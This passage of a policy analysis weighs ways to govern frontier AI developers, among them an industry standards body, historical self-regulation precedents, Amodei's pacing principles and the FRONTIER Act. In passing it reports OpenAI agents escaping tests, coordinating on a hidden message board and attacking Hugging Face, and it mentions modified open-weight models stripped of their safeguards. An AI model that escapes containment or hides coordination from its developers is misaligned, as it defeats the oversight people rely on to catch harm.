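The right-hand column of the table draws on Asianet Newsable and on 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, who both summarised The Information's report.

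| | Hassabis's proposal (July) | SAFA, according to unnamed sources (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test frontier models before release | Set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and set qualifications for auditors |
| Government oversight | Yes | None at first |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | No details |
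| Leadership | A board with an independent majority | Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar considered for chief executive, Condoleezza Rice and David Friedberg for chair |
| Testing | By the body, with government agencies | By third parties; the working group disagrees over whether SAFA should also run tests |
| Membership | Any developer with a model above the thresholds | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers not expected in the first round of evaluations |
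| Launch | Before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

The names suggest that the companies want credibility with both Republicans and Democrats. Krishnan advised the Trump administration on AI, Prabhakar ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Rice was secretary of state under President George W. Bush. But the working group had not yet formally approached everyone on its list, so the list shows whom the group wants more than who is willing to serve.

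The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. In July, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. A draft executive order later stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and reports that the White House then told the three companies to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved. If this is right, any large company that dislikes the plan can help keep the government out by continuing to object.

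SAFA had apparently not launched or appointed anyone by early December 2026, and OpenAI's 30 November statement on shared standards does not mention it. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August. He intends to spend more time on policy as chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Where FINRA gets its power

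FINRA enforces its rules, licenses brokers and monitors the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that its members fund through fees. In that respect it resembles the body that the AI companies are planning. The main difference is that brokers cannot choose to leave FINRA.

The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. Federal law now requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public to join such an association, which in practice means FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels therefore usually has to close. SAFA could also expel a developer, but the developer could keep selling its models.

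FINRA also cannot adopt most rules on its own. It files a draft with the SEC, which asks for public comment and then approves or rejects it. If an AI body were set up without a statute, no government agency could reject a rule that its members had made too weak. Independent board members could reject it, if the companies gave them a majority and could not easily replace them.

FINRA's inspections would be easier to reproduce by contract. FINRA examines firms every one to four years, depending on the risk they pose. It can demand documents and testimony, and bar people from the industry if they refuse. Developers could agree to give SAFA's inspectors similar access. But if a developer later refused an inspection, SAFA could only sue it, publicise the refusal or expel it.

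Fines would be harder to copy because US courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties meant purely as punishment. Developers could get around this by paying a deposit and agreeing on who would decide whether they had forfeited it. The deposit would have to exceed what a developer could gain by speeding ahead alone, which could be many billions of dollars for a company that expects its next model to put it far ahead of its rivals.

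Even with a statute behind it, FINRA can impose penalties that are too small to deter large brokers. Its largest was about $70 million in fines and compensation, which it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay in 2021, when Robinhood's revenue was about $1.8 billion. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokers find an occasional fine cheaper than complying, according to Kahn.

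Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, but SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not a neutral critic, but it based its count on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

The government's role also limits what FINRA can do to its members. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Congress could require AI developers to join a similar body and let it expel them, but it would probably have to let a government agency review how the body used these powers.

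### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

The three companies already belong to an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as testing models for biological risks and writing safety frameworks. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research.

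In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is the first and weakest of the five forms of sharing. The Forum has no inspectors, and a member that ignores a warning faces no penalty. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members warned one another about agents escaping from tests before the Hugging Face attack.

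SAFA would go further if it set binding rules on what developers must report and decided who was qualified to audit them. 李 cites someone who had worked with the Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. That person thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public concern.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The nuclear power industry is the most encouraging precedent. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

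About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for around two weeks. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare with others'. A bad grade also raises the premium that the operators' mutual insurer charges.

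In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that competitors' staff were willing to criticise one another so openly because the operators believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield would call this a shared downside.

But peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, and the owner acted only after the government closed the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a severe letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

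American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Fewer unplanned shutdowns account for part of the increase. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and there were no nonmembers for comparison.

AI developers share a fear of an accident, but competition would make INPO harder for them to copy. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so one company could teach another to run its reactors better without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an inspector who sees how one trains its models learns things the other would like to know. SAFA would therefore need inspectors who did not work for a competitor, and would lose some of the current expertise that makes INPO's teams useful.

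The United States also has no AI regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The export-control order against Anthropic shows that the government can stop a release when it wants to, which may frighten developers into cooperating. But the government had set no rules in advance that a developer could have followed to protect itself.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, which committed its members to common codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning. In the programme's early years, the association did not require independent inspections or punish members that fell short.

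Many chemical companies did not belong to the association, so Andrew King and Michael Lenox could compare members with non-members, which is impossible for INPO. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), they used the US government's register of toxic releases to follow chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of plants of similar size in the same line of business.

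King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

Companies that join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways that affect pollution, so the comparison alone does not prove that joining slowed their progress. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, tries to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001, and estimates that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

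But when the same two researchers studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies that already want to avoid accidents can benefit from common codes and shared experience, even if nobody punishes them for ignoring them. Preventing accidents fits the second two-developer game, in which going fast hurts the developer that does it, while pollution is closer to the first game, in which promises without penalties fail.

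If the same pattern holds for AI, SAFA could do some good without sanctions by helping developers contain their tests and spot agents that misbehave, because an escaped agent is expensive and embarrassing for its developer. Slowing down is much more like cutting pollution, which mainly benefits other people. Neither precedent gives much reason to expect a voluntary body to achieve a slowdown.

### Speed, knowledge and access

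Supporters expect an industry body to move faster than a legislature. In July, Hassabis thought his could be running within months. By September, the planned launch had slipped, possibly to early 2027, and the companies still disagreed about basic functions such as testing. Meanwhile, California's governor ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September and published its recommendations on 18 November. They propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

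Recommendations are not yet law, and a supporter of an industry-run body could reply that speed matters more after the body exists. Tests of AI models go out of date within months, and SAFA could replace an outdated test without waiting for a vote in Congress. This is a good argument for letting technical experts write the tests, but a legislature could arrange that without giving the companies control of the body, by setting the duties itself and leaving the details to specialists.

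The argument from technical knowledge is stronger, at least in the United States. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models, but some members of SAFA's working group think it lacks the resources to test them thoroughly. Its director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. An industry body could pay enough to attract people who understand the newest models and could buy the computing power to test them.

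Critics reply that many of those people come from the companies they would be judging. Kahn reports that Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, considers self-regulation unworkable because it creates conflicts of interest. To address this, Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority and tests that developers cannot see in advance. These measures would help, but there are few independent experts. Paul Christiano, for example, one of the scientific advisers SAFA reportedly has in mind, advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

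Some also dispute who counts as an expert with a legitimate interest. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

The last advantage is that developers can give an industry body access to their models before release without waiting for a law to compel them, and they may speak more openly to it than to a government that could prosecute them. But access only helps if somebody acts on what the testers find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement that companies fix the faults found.

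SAFA's founders could write such a requirement into its membership agreement, but a developer could still resign when a repair, or a slowdown of the kind Hassabis described, became too expensive. On 30 November Amodei argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His company is helping to plan SAFA, so he presumably considers it useful but insufficient.

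Developers could make resignation more costly without waiting for Congress. Large customers and insurers could insist on membership, much as the nuclear operators' insurer rewards good grades from INPO. But they would have little reason to do so until SAFA had shown it was willing to fail a model from one of its founding companies.

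## The case for binding law instead of agreement among companies

A developer can leave an industry body, but it can escape a law only by giving up the market that the law governs, and few developers could do without the United States or the European Union. A voluntary standard binds the companies that accept it, and the danger may come from one that doesn't. Joseph Miller, who founded PauseAI UK, a group that wants AI development to slow down, doubts that even the leading developers will do enough unless governments step in, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

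A law also binds each company regardless of what the others do, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't need to trust each other, agree on wording or worry about whether competition law allows them to make a deal. A legislature can set a penalty large enough to make caution the better choice for both.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now also considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants legally enforceable standards for the whole frontier AI industry, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

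### Amodei's five principles

In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei thought it was too early for anything stricter, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. By June 2026, he was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft.

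Anthropic's CEO proposed that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could run the tests itself or license and inspect private testers, and it could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

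The June proposal concentrated on release. The principles that Amodei published on 30 November, after the Hugging Face attack, also cover training and use inside the company. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as follows:

1. *Risk assessment.* A developer assesses alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release. It also reports serious incidents.
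2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
4. *A waiting period.* A developer waits before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
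5. *Power to halt training or deployment.* Regulators stop a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values.

The second principle requires a regulator to show that someone has found an unacceptable risk, but the fifth would let a regulator stop a model because its developer's safety work had not kept up with its abilities, even if no test had found it to be dangerous. The fifth is the most demanding of the five principles and also the least complete, because its thresholds have no values.

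### The waiting period

When a developer finishes training a model that is better at AI research than its predecessor, it can immediately use that model to develop the next one. Each generation could then arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to examine each one. Amodei's waiting period would interrupt this cycle for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. During that time, the developer could use the new model for safety work but not to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Mynavi News explains that the wait would give human researchers time to study how the model behaves.

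Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Security and alignment researchers can use the model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use, and capability research can continue with older models. Amodei describes the trial as an experiment and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

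In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) wrote that the inadequacy of Anthropic's offer left him almost speechless. He supposed, optimistically in his view, that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

The real delay would probably be shorter than the sum of the waits, because research continues in the meantime. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and the new one would make it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the developer uses the old model to do what would take people 120 days. With the new model, the same work would have taken 40 days, so the wait costs 20 days. In general:

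delay = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model made research ten times as fast as it is with people alone, the same wait would set the developer back 48 days. The rule therefore slows a developer most after a large jump in ability, which is when Amodei most wants a delay.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a more detailed forecasting model of AI development by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They give the same explanation, that developers keep working with a model only slightly behind the newest. These figures depend on one forecasting model of a process nobody has observed, but they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would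 provide.

The wait may be more useful as a chance to catch problems, and the agency can extend it if evaluators find something worrying. But OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face about seven weeks after the first sign of its agents' message board. A similar problem could easily go unnoticed for 14 days, and perhaps for 60.

A law would also have to define which models trigger the wait. Otherwise, a developer might make several small improvements, none of which counted as a much more capable model. Developers could also abuse the exemption for safety work, because software that helps people monitor training can also speed it up. Embedded evaluators could check how a developer was using the new model, so Amodei's fourth principle depends on his third.

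### OpenAI's call for federal law and the FRONTIER Act

On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists mandatory evaluations of models before deployment.

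The following week, Lehane supported part of the FRONTIER Act. A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI backs the act's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act in the House on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes the bill's AI rules as the strongest yet proposed at the federal level.

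A developer's duties would depend on its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years, and each group would also have the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
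| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier would check whether the safeguards are adequate. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous expected benefits could therefore pass while being quite dangerous.

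A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

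Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year for a single continuing violation. A developer might gain more than that by speeding ahead, so the power to stop a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

The bill would partly meet Amodei's first three principles. It has no waiting period, and it sets no common capability threshold because each developer would choose its own thresholds under minimum federal rules. The government could stop a model only once a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

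### What enacted laws already require

Several laws already impose common duties on the leading developers. This table compares the three with the most detailed duties:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers above the same two thresholds | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
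| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Document all general-purpose models; for those with systemic risk, also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents |
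| Who oversees them | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| From when | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 |

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

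SB 53 does not require an outside audit. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent third parties to evaluate and audit AI systems, according to The Business Times. New California laws usually take effect the following January. OpenAI endorsed both bills, along with two other California bills, and acknowledged that it had previously declined to endorse some of the four.

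The American laws mainly standardise disclosure. Each developer publishes a framework on the same subjects but chooses its own capability thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them. The EU goes further, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company for refusing. But the EU's duties apply to models on its market, so they are poorly suited to a research model that never leaves the company.

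SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the attack, so it did not meet that test, although a separate category for models that deceive their developers might have applied. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses the same figures for catastrophic risk but would make loss of control reportable even if it caused no injuries.

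### Whether legislatures are too slow

The FRONTIER Act began in June as part of a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The draft was later split into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

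Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simpler rule in 2025. Their bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It has not become law either.

Even if the FRONTIER Act passed quickly, there would be a gap before the first audits. The act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules and large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If it became law in December 2026, the audits might not begin until December 2027. The damage Amodei warned of in September could come well before then.

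Fathom would leave testing methods to competing verifiers. Under the bill, the verifiers would propose their own tests and update them as the technology changed, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete.

This makes the law easier to update, but someone still has to invent tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in an earlier OpenAI blueprint for federal law relied on methods that did not yet exist. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act lets the government license a verifier only if every part of its plan is adequate, so officials might have to choose between licensing nobody and accepting weak methods. But an industry standards body wouldn't know how to design these tests either, so this is not much of a reason to prefer one.

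State laws are the better answer to the objection that legislation is too slow. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws while Congress was still debating, and large developers cannot easily avoid these laws.

### Regulators that make mistakes or take sides

Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Wrongly blocking a model delays its benefits, and wrongly approving one gives the public false confidence. He would therefore limit the power to block releases to the four risks in his June essay and add protections against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism towards particular companies.

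The FRONTIER Act contains protections of this kind. The Commerce Secretary would need written findings to issue a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify any order, and could also go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies more predictability than Anthropic had with the export-control order in June.

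Capture by the industry is harder to prevent, because a very large developer would choose its own verifier, and a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence and by revoking a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored, which gives it a good reason to put problems in writing. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its customers for years before anyone discovered its mistakes.

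Another weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Eventually a dangerous model might take fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its developer would have no duties under the bill unless Congress amended it.

Some critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that suit them. Axios expected Amodei's June proposal to revive accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says instead that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes.

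### Federal override and the White House

A federal law could also weaken the rules that already exist. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission quickly rejected it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip another bill of a ten-year ban on state AI rules.

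The FRONTIER Act's narrower override would bar states from imposing new requirements for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting, but would still let them regulate how people use AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the override targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

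In his November essay, Amodei calls for a federal law that mainly sets minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and would accept an override of state law only on the specific matters that federal law already covers. But Diario TI reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. Anthropic may have changed its position, or its lobbying may not match its chief executive's essay.

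If a federal law overrode state laws immediately but its own duties took effect a year later, developers could have fewer obligations during that year than they have now. Congress could avoid this by leaving the state laws in force until the federal duties apply.

President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that he believes hold back AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Washington dismissed Amodei's September call for pacing as a hoax. If Trump vetoed a safety bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

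The administration has supported some measures. Trump signed an order in June on cyber threats from AI and later backed the voluntary White House Accord. He has also repeatedly endorsed Obernolte, who may be able to win over Republicans who would ignore a Democratic proposal. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing.

A president who signed the FRONTIER Act could still weaken it, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who writes its rules and licenses its verifiers. State attorneys general could sue developers that broke those rules, even if federal prosecutors did nothing, but could not strengthen the rules or order a developer to suspend a dangerous model.

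## The case against joint rules, from two opposite sides

Some critics think common rules for developers, whether imposed by law or by an industry body, would protect the largest companies and slow down useful work. Others think such rules would give official approval to something nobody knows how to do safely, and want development to stop instead. Dario Amodei's essays on pacing have drawn both complaints.

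### Protection from competitors

Three days after Amodei's September essay, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Such an exemption would let rivals make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. The Indian Express reported that he thought the companies were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes a shorter version, that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Ferguson was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic.

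The combination worries him more than either request would alone. An exemption alone would let the leading companies agree to slow down, but a newcomer could overtake them. Regulation alone might keep newcomers out, but the leaders would still have to compete with each other. Together, they would remove both sources of competition. In August, Ferguson had called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, today's leaders could not keep a cartel going for long unless something other than cost kept new companies out.

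How suspicious to be of the companies depends partly on what they want. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse, although they support safety talks and propose a way to structure them.

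Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, objects mainly to who would write the rules. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but thinks a small group of companies with the same commercial interests should not design them "behind an antitrust waiver". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares the plan to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating agencies official status, without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

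Cohere signed the Paris call in November, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and six governments, so Gomez can accept common standards, at least when governments help write them. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had similarly recommended accepting AI executives' offer to share the work of setting standards with governments, provided that government and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable.

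Max von Thun, the Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, believes many of the safety concerns are sincere. But he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competitors and have little to stop customers from leaving. He does not want governments to let them "basically form a safety cartel", and prefers duties set by law, as in the EU's AI Act. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it "very suspicious timing" that American companies called for pacing just as Chinese rivals were undercutting their prices. Both spoke to Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

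Gomez has commercial interests too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. Motives are a poor guide here because "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist" (Goble, 2026, *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*). A better test is how a given rule would affect a smaller competitor.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. It is easiest when the rule imposes a cost that stays the same however much a company sells.

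Suppose audits, reports and the staff to prepare them cost every developer $20 million a year, and both companies below have a 15% profit margin before that expense. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $65 billion | $200 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.03% | 10% |
| Profit before compliance | $9.75 billion | $30 million |
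| Profit after compliance | $9.73 billion | $10 million |

The small developer loses two-thirds of its profit. The large one would recover its costs if the rule drove away enough competitors to raise its revenue by 0.2%. The large developer could therefore support the rule for purely selfish reasons, even if it also believed the rule made AI safer.

Some developers are that small. Asplund's *Cohere at $150M ARR* estimated Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $150 million in October 2025, so a $20 million bill would have taken about 13% of it. Thorough oversight could cost far more than $20 million. Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation work, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, the small developer's entire revenue. A smaller company would presumably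 need a smaller contract, so not all of this cost is fixed.

Legislators can remove most of the problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place most of their duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the small developer in the table would avoid most of the cost. The burden would be heaviest for a company just above that threshold, at 4% of its revenue. Because this maximum is the fixed cost divided by the threshold, legislators would have to raise the threshold to $2 billion to keep every company's burden below 1%.

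Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) warns that if federal approval depended on model size, Anthropic would get through and startups would not. But a startup would need no approval until it trained a model above the threshold, and Amodei's June proposal had such a threshold, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). The warning is more reasonable for a well-funded startup trying to reach the frontier. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of such a company once it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years and had enough revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would add 6% to that spending, which is unwelcome but unlikely to decide whether the company survives.

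An industry body could also charge companies in proportion to their revenue. If the two companies in the table split the cost of $40 million of audits this way, the smaller one would owe about $123,000.

Neither solution stops a large company from influencing the tests. aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can meet it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could set up their standards body, exempt every startup and still choose tests that are hard for Meta to pass. Independent control over the tests would do more to prevent this than a generous exemption.

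### Open-weight developers

A size threshold helps developers of open-weight models less, because anyone can download, run and modify those models' trained parameters. Meta is far too large for any exemption, and some safety duties become impossible once a model is published. A developer can watch for misuse, repair a fault or withdraw the model while it runs only on the developer's own servers, but not once copies are on other people's computers.

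Other people can also remove a model's safeguards. Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire told Tom's Hardware that these "abliterated" versions have no new abilities but will answer requests that the original refused. If the law held developers responsible for every modified copy, few companies would publish their models. If it ignored modified copies, a developer could pass a safety test because of safeguards that users could later remove.

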